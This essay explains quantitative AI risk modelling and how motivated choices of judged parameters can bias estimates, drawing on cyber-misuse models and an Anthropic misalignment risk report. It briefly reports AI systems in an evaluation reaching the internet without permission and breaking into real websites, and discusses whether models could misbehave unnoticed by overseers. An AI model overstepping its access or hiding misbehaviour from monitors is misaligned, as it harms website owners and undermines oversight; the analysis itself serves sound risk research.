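# Protecting quantitative AI risk models from motivated choices of parameters

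## How a quantitative risk model turns judgements into a number

Quantitative risk analysis means estimating numerically how likely harmful events are and how much damage they would do. Engineers developed much of the method for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and it has since spread to aviation, spaceflight, environmental protection and finance. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, mainly to the risk that people will misuse an AI system, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and the risk that people will lose control of the system.

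A risk model combines many inputs into one estimate. In an established industry, many of those inputs are measured, but most inputs to AI risk models are people's judgements because the data do not exist. The people who supply these judgements often work for, take money from or campaign against the organisations that the estimate affects, so they may have reasons to prefer a particular result.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

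Much of the later literature starts from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew from their work as risk consultants. Anyone who asks about a risk, they argued, is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the harm *x* that it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

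R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, … N

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later gave an example in which harm has several components. The scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01 percent, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental trouble and a loss of reputation.

In this definition, "probability" means a measure of a state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin. To set the scale for probability, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. In this sense, an analyst can assign a probability to something that has never happened, and a shortage of data is the reason to use probabilities.

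The definition requires that two rational people with the same evidence arrive at the same probability, whatever their temperaments. Kaplan spelled out what this excludes, including politics, special interests and wishful thinking. This standard is demanding, and the definition provides no way to check whether a given person has met it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company is about to release an AI model and wants to know how much damage criminals would do with its help. Its analysts consider one scenario, in which an attacker locks up a business's data and demands a ransom. They expect 200 attackers a year, making one attempt each. To succeed, an attacker has to complete four steps: get into the network, take control of the main machines, lock the data and disable the backups. The analysts think each step works half the time, and they put the harm from a successful attack at 10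 million dollars. The arithmetic is short:

- Chance that one attempt succeeds: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen
- Successful attacks per year: 200 × 0.0625 = 12.5
- Expected harm per year: 12.5 × 10 million dollars = 125 million dollars

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Paté-Cornell (2025) states in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the probability of A and B together is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The probability of one half for locking the data must therefore apply to an attacker who already controls the machines. An expert who pictures the average criminal will probably give too low an estimate, since the attackers who get that far are likely to be the skilled ones.

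Published models of AI risk have many more inputs but a similar structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the resulting harm.

The company now compares its estimate of 125 million dollars with a risk threshold, which is a level of estimated risk above which a company or regulator must act, for example by delaying a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a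 risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. If the threshold in the example is 100 million dollars a year, the company's estimate is above it, so the company has to either hold the model back or add safeguards and estimate the risk again.

AI developers mostly do not work this way yet. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), they treat capability as a stand-in for risk and rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle, but that AI risk estimates were too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to guide where they set capability thresholds. One drawback they listed is that a risk threshold may give companies an incentive to produce artificially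 low estimates.

### Uncertain inputs and Monte Carlo simulation

The analysts don't know that each step works half the time. They can express their doubt with a probability distribution, which spreads belief over all the values an input might take. A common way to get one is to ask an expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest, and then fit a curve to the answers.

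Monte Carlo simulation shows how this doubt affects the result. A computer draws one value for each uncertain input from its distribution, calculates the harm, records it and starts again, usually thousands of times. The recorded results form a distribution for the harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), a guide for its risk assessors, traces the technique to the 1940s.

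In the example, suppose each of the four probabilities can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely and each probability drawn independently. The average harm stays at 125 million dollars, but about 90 percent of runs fall between 50 and 240 million, and only about 60 percent exceed the threshold of 100 million. The analysts' own beliefs therefore imply about a 40 percent chance that the expected harm is below the threshold. The simulation can't determine whether a 60 percent chance of exceeding it is enough to hold back a release.

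The average is 125 million dollars if there is no connection between the steps. But all four probabilities may depend on the same unknown, such as how capable the AI model really is, and then they will be high or low together. If they move together perfectly, the average rises to about 166 million dollars, even though the analysts have not changed their view of any single step.

Some spread would also remain even if every input were exactly right, because one year might bring nine successful attacks and the next sixteen. In its guide, the EPA calls such real differences variability and asks analysts to keep it separate from uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge. Further study can describe variability but usually cannot reduce it.

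A more basic weakness is that very different risks can have the same average. A catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years and costs 125 billion dollars also averages 125 million dollars a year, but few people would regard it as the same risk as a dozen ransom attacks. Kaplan and Garrick therefore objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" and wrote "probability and consequence" instead. They wanted a curve showing how likely the harm is to reach each level, and a family of curves where the inputs are uncertain. Paté-Cornell similarly points out that a cautious decision maker gives extra weight to the extremes, which an average leaves out.

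### Where the inputs come from

The numbers in a risk model are of four kinds, and they differ in how far evidence can settle them.

Measured inputs come from direct records of the quantity in question. Insurance claims could supply the figure of 10 million dollars per attack, and police reports might give a rough count of attackers. Where there are few records, analysts draw on similar cases. Paté-Cornell recalls that the designers of the first nuclear power plants learned from the reactors in US Navy submarines, which were similar but not identical.

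Inferred inputs start from a risk indicator, which is something measurable that bears on the number the risk model needs. For AI, the usual indicator is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers give to many AI systems. Someone then has to link the measured score to a claim that hasn't been measured, such as that criminals with help from a system with that score would get into a network half the time.

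Experts supply judged inputs directly, without using an indicator. A judged parameter is a number in a risk model that a person supplies by judgement because no adequate measurement exists. The term also covers inferred inputs when a person drew the inference. Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions both essential and controversial. She writes that experts may not know the limits of their own knowledge, and that some may try to bend the information towards the decision they prefer. She advises confining them to the parts of an analysis in which they have real experience. This advice is hard to follow in AI risk, because the numbers for which expert judgement is most needed often concern events that nobody has experienced.

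Policy inputs are choices about what to count. The category goes back to Morgan and Henrion (1990), who distinguished in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty* between being unsure about the outside world and being unsure about what we want or what to do. The example counts harm in dollars, so if an attack on a hospital delays an operation and a patient dies, the model includes the bill but not the death. No amount of data could show that this is the right way to count. The threshold of 100 million dollars is also a policy choice, although it is used in the decision rather than the estimate. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set it, because doing so means weighing harms against benefits and against the cost of safeguards.

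The list of scenarios is partly a policy input too. The ransom model leaves out espionage, sabotage and anything its developers did not think of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, argued that nobody should trust its total because the list of possible accidents is endless and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add a category called "other" and give it a probability like any other scenario, using the fact that nothing in the category has happened so far. That fact is stronger evidence after decades of running similar reactors than after a few months with a new AI model.

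The baseline is the risk without AI assistance, and the uplift is the change in that risk when AI is available. In practice, developers use "baseline" more loosely. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If a new model is acceptable whenever it is only slightly riskier than the previous one, the total risk can rise substantially without any single release looking dangerous.

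### Why AI models contain so few measurements

There is little or no data on many of the events that worry people most. Ransom attacks on businesses are common enough to provide some statistics for the baseline, but biological attacks are very rare, and Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they may reflect publicity more than likelihood or severity.

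AI systems also change faster than researchers can gather evidence about them. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, are about as close to direct measurement as the field has. But they are expensive, and each covers only particular models. Murray and colleagues judged in late 2025 that the results of uplift studies go out of date too quickly to base a risk model on. They also judged that reports of AI incidents were still too scarce for robust statistics and might be of little relevance to newer systems. They chose benchmarks instead, which are cheap and easy to repeat on the next model. Benchmarks also go out of date, because they can't distinguish the leading systems once those systems all score near the maximum.

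Engineers can often assess a new machine from its design because they know what each part is for and roughly how often similar parts fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI developers cannot do this, because the inner structure of their systems comes from an optimisation process run on vast amounts of data, not from part-by-part design. Laboratory tests give only limited assurance about how a system will behave elsewhere. An analyst who needs a probability for next year's model must therefore rely on an indicator, an expert's judgement or a decision about what to leave out.

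### Why analysts quantify anyway

Paté-Cornell thinks that giving up on numbers and calling the risk "moderate" makes matters worse. Verbal assessments tend to mix facts with the writer's feelings, and they usually ignore how one failure makes another more likely. You also can't compare a word with a threshold of 100 million dollars.

Numbers make disagreement easier to locate. Two analysts who both call a risk "significant" may mean different things. If they each fill in the same model, they can compare their inputs line by line and may find that they disagree only about the backups. They can also run a sensitivity analysis, which ranks the inputs by how much each contributes to the spread of the result, to find where better evidence would help most.

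People can also see when a numerical estimate turns out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues describe a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the level without AI. If recorded losses then stay flat, the modellers have good reason to recheck their inputs. This check works well for frequent harms but poorly for rare ones, because thirty years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the true annual chance was one in a thousand or one in a hundred.

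The usual worry about these models is false precision. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying risk, warn that people give too much weight to a figure that looks exact. A figure of 125 million dollars looks equally exact whether or not all four probabilities behind it are guesses.

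## The judged inputs in current models of AI misuse and loss of control

Two recent risk models are published in enough detail for readers to find the guesses behind the results. One covers people who use AI to attack computer networks, and the other covers AI systems that act against the wishes of the company running them.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method from its companion paper to nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the project.

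Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in US dollars from each success. The team estimated these factors for the baseline and again for attackers with AI help. All six steps of the work involved judgement.

| Step | What it produces | Who supplies the judgement |
|---|---|---|
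| 1. Choose scenarios | Nine types of attack | The team, with four cybersecurity experts |
| 2. Build the risk models | The stages an attacker must complete | The team |
| 3. Quantify the baseline | Values without AI help | The team, from records and case studies; one expert reviews each model |
| 4. Choose risk indicators | Two benchmarks, with tasks in order of difficulty | The team; for one benchmark, a language model ranks the tasks and an expert checks some of them |
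| 5. Estimate the uplift | Values with AI help | Nine human experts for one scenario; a language model for all nine, with one expert checking |
| 6. Combine the estimates | A distribution for yearly damage | The team chooses the curves and weights; a computer runs the simulation |

The team kept only attack scenarios in which they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference. Their finding that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on cyberattacks in general.

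The team took the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They left out a tactic if failing at it would not clearly stop the attack, and they sometimes set a tactic's probability of success at 100 percent to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. The attacker has to succeed at every remaining tactic, so the number of tactics affects the estimated harm. In the ransom example, a fifth step with a probability of one half would cut the expected harm from 125 million dollars to 62.5 million, unless the analysts raised their other estimates to compensate.

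Another team could reasonably have built a different model. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how much AI reduces the cost of an attack and concentrated on the steps that use at least a tenth of the attacker's resources.

The baseline is the part closest to measurement. The team collected rates from the press, government agencies, police, and security vendors and consultancies, mostly for years before criminals widely used AI. One specialist then reviewed each risk model, and the team usually accepted any change the specialist suggested, so one person's judgment could determine the final value of a number that began as a statistic.

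In all nine models, as in the ransom example, harm means economic damage only, even in the scenarios about sabotaging infrastructure. The team also assumed throughout that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, so the estimates leave out any protection from the developer's safeguards.

### From a benchmark task to a probability

The team considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and then merged the rankings.

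Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). The team still used both benchmarks for the stages that involve it, assuming that an AI system's skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of its skill at deception. They list this as a limitation.

The experts estimated, for example, how likely a moderately skilled criminal group would be to get into a small company's network with help from an AI system that can complete every task in the ranking up to a given one. Researchers can measure whether an AI system completes that task, but the rest of the estimate is judgement.

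The ransom scenario for small businesses has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert answers 50 questions. Each answer takes four numbers (a best guess, two limits and a confidence level), so each expert gives 200 numbers in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the team did not ask about stages at which attackers already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

When a better AI system comes out, an analyst can enter its score into the model and get a risk estimate without consulting the experts again. Even years later, that estimate will depend on the experts' judgements in 2025 about what criminals could do with systems that did not yet exist.

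Next, the team turned each answer into a curve. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, an upper limit *b* and a peak *m*. Its mean follows from those three numbers:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The expert's best guess becomes the peak of the distribution, and a computer finds the limits that best match the expert's range and stated confidence. If the best guess is 200 attackers and the limits are 100 and 1,000, the mean is about 317. If the expert gives a higher top value that moves the upper limit to 3,000, the mean rises to 650. The best guess is still 200, so a reviewer who compares only best guesses will miss the change.

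In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks an expert at random and draws every factor from that person's curves, so it never combines one expert's estimates with another's. Suppose one expert thinks that AI will triple both the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and another expects no change in either. The first expert's estimates multiply the risk by nine and the second's by one, for an average of five. If the analysts averaged each factor across the experts first, both factors would double and the risk would be multiplied by four.

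Every expert has the same chance of selection, so the method gives their judgements equal weight. But equal weights don't give the experts equal influence on the mean. If eight experts' answers each imply damage of 100 million dollars and the ninth's imply 5 billion, the mean is about 644 million, most of which comes from the ninth expert.

### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They call the nine a convenience sample, meaning the people available rather than a representative group. The experts worked on one scenario, ransom attacks on small businesses. They followed the IDEA protocol, a structured elicitation method in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again.

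Their answers differed far more for quantities than for probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because nobody knows what solving the hardest tasks implies for real attacks, and partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The team also tested whether experts knew when to be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A high correlation means that the expert was less certain where the others disagreed, but it doesn't show that the expert was accurate. A well-informed expert who confidently rejected a mistaken consensus would have a low correlation, and all nine experts might have been far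 from the truth.

Some experts gave odd answers. One gave a value for attackers with AI help that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. In a panel of nine, each expert supplies about 11 percent of the simulation runs, so one expert's mistake can noticeably affect the results.

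Nine risk models need thousands of estimates, and a human panel takes weeks or months to produce a few hundred. The team therefore simulated experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one. A human specialist checked all the results for implausible values.

For the ransom scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. The total increase in risk implied by the human experts' answers could be more than ten times as large as that implied by the simulated experts' answers.

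Moderate differences can grow this much because the factors are multiplied. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if one group's estimates of two of them are 70 percent lower than the other's, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times as large, or about eleven times smaller, even if the groups agree on everything else.

Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may underestimate the total risk. The comparison can't establish this, because nobody knows the true values. The human results also had a long upper tail, with a mean loss higher than the loss in three quarters of the runs. That mean depends on a minority of runs with very large losses, which may reflect the views of only one or two of the nine experts.

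The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could do a harder task, which was a plain error of logic because the instructions stated that the system could also do all the easier ones. The human estimates rose steadily with difficulty, but the layout of the questions may have contributed to this, since the humans saw all the tasks side by side.

The choice of whom to ask is therefore an input to the model, and in this case it affects the result more than most of the probabilities do. A company with a risk threshold of 100 million dollars could be above the threshold with one panel and below it with the other, with no change to the stages of the attack. Eight of the nine scenarios have uplift estimates only from simulated experts. These experts ran on a language model from Anthropic, one of the companies whose releases such estimates might delay. Nothing in the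 comparison suggests that this caused the low estimates, but anyone who commissions simulated experts has to choose a language model, and the choice may affect the result.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They see more promise in comparisons within and between the models, such as their finding that all four factors contribute to the increase in risk and none plays the key role. But these comparisons depend on the same inputs, so if the simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities, the quantities will also look less important than they are.

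### Estimates of biological misuse

Cybercrime at least produces a steady supply of cases. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. The limit is loose, as it is for any rare harm, and it doesn't show how much AI might add to the risk.

In two 2025 papers, one written alone and one with Halstead, Righetti tried to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic. As Murray and colleagues describe the reasoning, the researchers start from a hypothetical result, such as AI causing a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the probability of such an epidemic.

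An uplift study could in principle measure the ten points, but not how many people with that ability would want to cause an epidemic or how often an attempt would lead to one. These two inputs probably affect the result most. If the estimate multiplies them, doubling either one doubles the added risk. There are hardly any cases from which to estimate either, so both would remain judged parameters even after a better laboratory study.

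### A misalignment model with ratings in words

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 takes a different approach to loss of control. The report covers several kinds of risk, and the part on misalignment contains the most explicit model. It applies to Claude Mythos 5 and to a somewhat more capable AI system that Anthropic calls "Model 2" and uses only internally.

Here, a computation inside an AI system counts as misaligned if it could influence the system's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for its models. The risk is the catastrophic harm Anthropic expects from such computations, minus the harm it expects to prevent.

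Anthropic first lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI system undermining safety research or interfering with decisions in a major government. It handles two things separately: harm through any other pathway, and misalignment that someone creates on purpose. It rates both risks as low. The remainder is the "covered risk", which has three parts:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

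Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think that it exists. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across a broad range of situations, so it would probably show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow circumstances that tests might plausibly miss. Each part is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

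An engineer would recognise this structure, but Anthropic fills it in with words.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low, jointly with harm | Low, jointly with probability | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through the argument claim by claim. He calls the two equations accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition. Any risk is either known or unknown, and any expected harm can be divided into these factors. The equations therefore provide no evidence, and the conclusion depends on how well Anthropic can support the ratings.

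There is no standard rule for multiplying ratings expressed in words. "Very low" times "somewhat low" might be negligible, but it might not be if the harm in the empty cell is large enough. One remedy is to tie each level of likelihood to a stated range of odds, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in the method that Murray and colleagues summarise. The ranges are wide, but an outsider can check whether a rating falls in the right one. Undefined words also make disagreement harder to express. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for a different risk.

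Several of the ratings also depend on the same claim, that the AI systems are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without Anthropic noticing. If that is true, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, which supports the low probabilities. Anthropic would also probably catch and limit any harm, which supports the low shares of unmitigated harm. In April, Anthropic made a similar argument about an earlier system in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), judging that the system was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the August report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about unnoticed misbehavior were false.

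Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take unknown pervasive misalignment. If the shared claim is true, suppose that the probability is 1 percent and the unmitigated share is 30 percent, so that 0.3 percent of the possible harm counts towards the risk. If the claim is false, suppose that the figures are 20 percent and 90 percent, which makes 18 percent. Now give the claim a 10 percent chance of being false:

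0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 18% = 2.07%

The result is about seven times what it would be if the claim were certainly true, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. It is about 1.2 percent if the claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, and about 3.8 percent if that chance is 20 percent. Many people would describe both chances as "unlikely", so using that word leaves the result uncertain by a factor of three.

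The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues explain that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims, each 95 percent certain, it is only 66 percent certain. Confidence falls less when the claims all depend on a shared claim, but an error in that claim can then invalidate the others.

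Mowshowitz thinks that the shared claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice as much as it expects to. During one evaluation, AI systems had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The episode counts against a low rating for unmitigated harm, because that rating depends on Anthropic noticing problems in time to act, but it does not show that the systems were hiding anything.

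The last judgement is the overall rating. Anthropic reasons that the separate ratings imply a "very low" covered risk, but it chose "low" because of its uncertainty. That is higher than the rating in its previous report, an increase that Axios linked to recent cybersecurity incidents in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The adjustment is cautious, but it doesn't come from any factor in the equation. Mowshowitz adds that it didn't change the total. Anthropic had already rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

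He disagrees most with the claim that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic knew which pathways were on the list when it worked out its defences, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a pathway it had not thought of. He compares this to testing a system on examples that its developers have already seen. The claim serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", but Anthropic describes the risk from that category with a word instead of assigning it a probability.

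Which harms to count is also a policy input. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and careless code because its model concerns harm from misaligned computations. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in the OpenAI incidents was a side effect of AI systems pursuing other goals, and that an AI system can do serious harm through carelessness alone. Anthropic could raise or lower its estimate by changing which harms it counts, even if its AI systems behaved exactly as before.

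## What counts as motivated tuning

When most inputs to a risk model come from human judgment, someone who cares about the result has room to influence it. Motivated tuning means choosing, revising or selectively checking a parameter because of the result it produces rather than the evidence for it. People can do this knowingly or without noticing.

Choosing a value counts as tuning, rather than ordinary judgement, if the same evidence would not have led to that value had it pushed the result the other way. Suppose an analyst working on the ransom example reads three incident reports and lowers the chance that attackers disable the backups from 0.5 to 0.4. The expected harm drops from 125 million dollars to 100 million, which is no longer above the threshold. If the analyst would still have chosen 0.4 had the lower value delayed the release, the reports explain the choice. If the analyst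 would then have found the reports unconvincing, the choice counts as tuning, even if 0.4 later proves correct, because the test concerns how the analyst arrived at the value.

Psychologists have tried a similar question as a cure for bias, beginning with *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment from that paper in which people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Participants told to be objective and unbiased still rated the studies on their own side more highly. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, and their bias disappeared. The question may therefore help sincere analysts. But the participants had only opinions at stake, not salaries or funding, so the experiment gives little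 reason to expect that the question would restrain someone who wants to mislead.

The definition allows analysts to have preferences. An organisation's concerns properly influence which risks it studies and where it sets a threshold, since those are policy choices. In *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), the philosopher Torsten Wilholt accepts that few people still think science can be separated from all outside influences, but he argues that some research is deficient because preferences influenced its outcome. Motivated tuning is a case of this, in which an analyst uses a preference instead of evidence to set a number that readers will take as a judgement about the world.

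### What the definition excludes

In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) divide the biases that distort a model's inputs into cognitive and motivational ones. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from the answer a formal rule would give. A motivational bias occurs when the desirability of an event, outcome or choice influences the judgement, consciously or not. They consider all motivational biases hard to correct, whereas logic or a better-designed question can fix many cognitive ones. They found only anecdotal evidence for the bias closest to motivated tuning, in which people shift probabilities towards a preferred option.

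Anchoring is a cognitive bias in which people who see an initial number adjust too little away from it. An expert who sees a baseline of 0.5 and answers 0.55 when the evidence supports 0.7 has made a serious error, but this isn't motivated tuning, because the expert would have made the same error whichever way it moved the result. The person who chose the baseline may have been tuning the result, however.

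Overconfidence is harder to tell apart from tuning because it can also push a result in one direction, so errors that all point the same way do not prove a motive. In the earlier PERT example, an overconfident expert who sets the upper limit at 600 attackers instead of 1,000 lowers the mean from about 317 to 250 and the expected harm by about a fifth, without intending to reduce the harm estimate.

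Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as motivational. Under the counterfactual test, whether it counts as motivated tuning depends on what the person is attached to. An expert convinced that criminals are too disorganised to make good use of AI would give a low probability even if low probabilities delayed the release, whereas an expert attached to the release would not. Honest disagreement also passes the test, because two experts who read the same evidence and give 0.3 and 0.6 would each keep their number whatever its effect on the result.

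Montibeller and von Winterfeldt count deliberately "conservative" estimates, which are common in environmental risk analysis, as a motivational bias. Suppose the ransom analysts believe that each of the four steps works half the time but enter 0.6 to add a safety margin. The expected harm rises to 259 million dollars. They chose 0.6 for its effect, so it fails the test if they present it as their estimate. If they publish both numbers and explain the difference, 0.5 is the judgement and the extra 0.1 is a policy input that a reader can remove.

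New evidence is the best reason to change a value. If a police report gives the number of attackers as 150 instead of 200, the expected harm falls from 125 million dollars to about 94 million. The revision is legitimate if the analysts would have accepted a figure of 250 from the same source just as readily. But if they consulted the report only because 125 million seemed too high, the decision to look was a form of tuning, even if the new figure is sound.

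### Small changes to every input

The ransom example has seven inputs, four of them probabilities. Lowering the result from 125 million dollars to the threshold of 100 million requires multiplying it by 0.8. Someone could do this by multiplying each input by the seventh root of 0.8, about 0.969, which lowers each one by only 3.1 percent.

| Input | Original | 3.1 percent lower | 10 percent lower |
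|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 200 | 194 | 180 |
| Attempts per attacker | 1 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Probability of each of the four steps | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.45 |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $9.69 million | $9 million |
| Expected harm per year | $125 million | $100 million | $60 million |

No single change in the table would look suspicious. Small changes can inflate an estimate just as easily. Raising each input by 10 percent gives about 244 million dollars, and raising each by 3.2 percent brings an honest estimate of 80 million up to the threshold. Models with more factors are even more sensitive. The published model of ransom attacks on small businesses has ten factors, and cutting each by 10 percent would reduce the estimated risk by about 65 percent.

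An experiment by Murray and colleagues gives some idea of how large a change a reviewer can detect. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasons to match. The expert knew that some values might be false and objected to all three. But the team had made large changes, from 50 percent to 85, from 70 to 90, and from 90 to 25. The expert suggested perhaps 60 percent instead of the false 85, which was still ten points above the team's real estimate, and said only that the false 90 percent felt a little high. If an honest reviewer and an honest team can be ten points apart, a shift from 50 percent to 45 is well within ordinary disagreement.

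The pattern of errors across all seven inputs is better evidence of motivated tuning than the error in any one of them. If each input is wrong by 10 percent in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by about a quarter. If all seven are wrong in the same direction, the result roughly halves or doubles. All seven would be too low by chance only once in 128 times. However, a reviewer needs independent values for all seven inputs to see this pattern, and an honest belief that affects every input, such as a low opinion of what the AI model can do, would also produce it.

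### Tuning without a false statement

An organisation can tune a result even if nobody ever enters a value they disbelieve. Suppose that an honest estimate has an even chance of exceeding the threshold, because judgements vary from one panel to the next. The company accepts any estimate below the threshold but orders a new one, to replace the old, whenever the estimate is above it. The final estimate then breaches the threshold only if two estimates in a row exceed it:

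0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the company is willing to order a second redo, the chance of a breach falls to 12.5 percent. Every estimate is made honestly, and the company can truthfully report that it double-checked a worrying result. A campaign group that redoes only the reassuring estimates raises the chance from 50 percent to 75 percent with one redo and 87.5 percent with two. If either redid every estimate regardless of the result, the chance would stay at 50 percent. The same bias arises on a smaller scale when only the experts who gave an unwelcome answer receive a follow-up question.

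This arithmetic assumes that each new estimate is independent of the last. A team that reuses the same experts and data will mostly repeat its first answer, so selectively redoing estimates has the most effect where they depend heavily on judgement.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured a similar problem in experimental psychology by simulating researchers looking for an effect that does not exist. A standard statistical test should wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. If the researchers collect 20 observations per group and add 10 more per group only when the first test finds nothing, the rate rises to 7.7 percent. The simulation also let them choose between two outcome measures, control for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Researchers who use all four options wrongly find an effect 61 percent of the time.

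Simmons and colleagues attribute motivated choices to ambiguity combined with the wish for a result, not to malice. They looked at about 30 published articles and found that the cut-off for discarding responses as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the desired result. Parameters set by judgment in an AI risk model usually leave at least as much room for choice.

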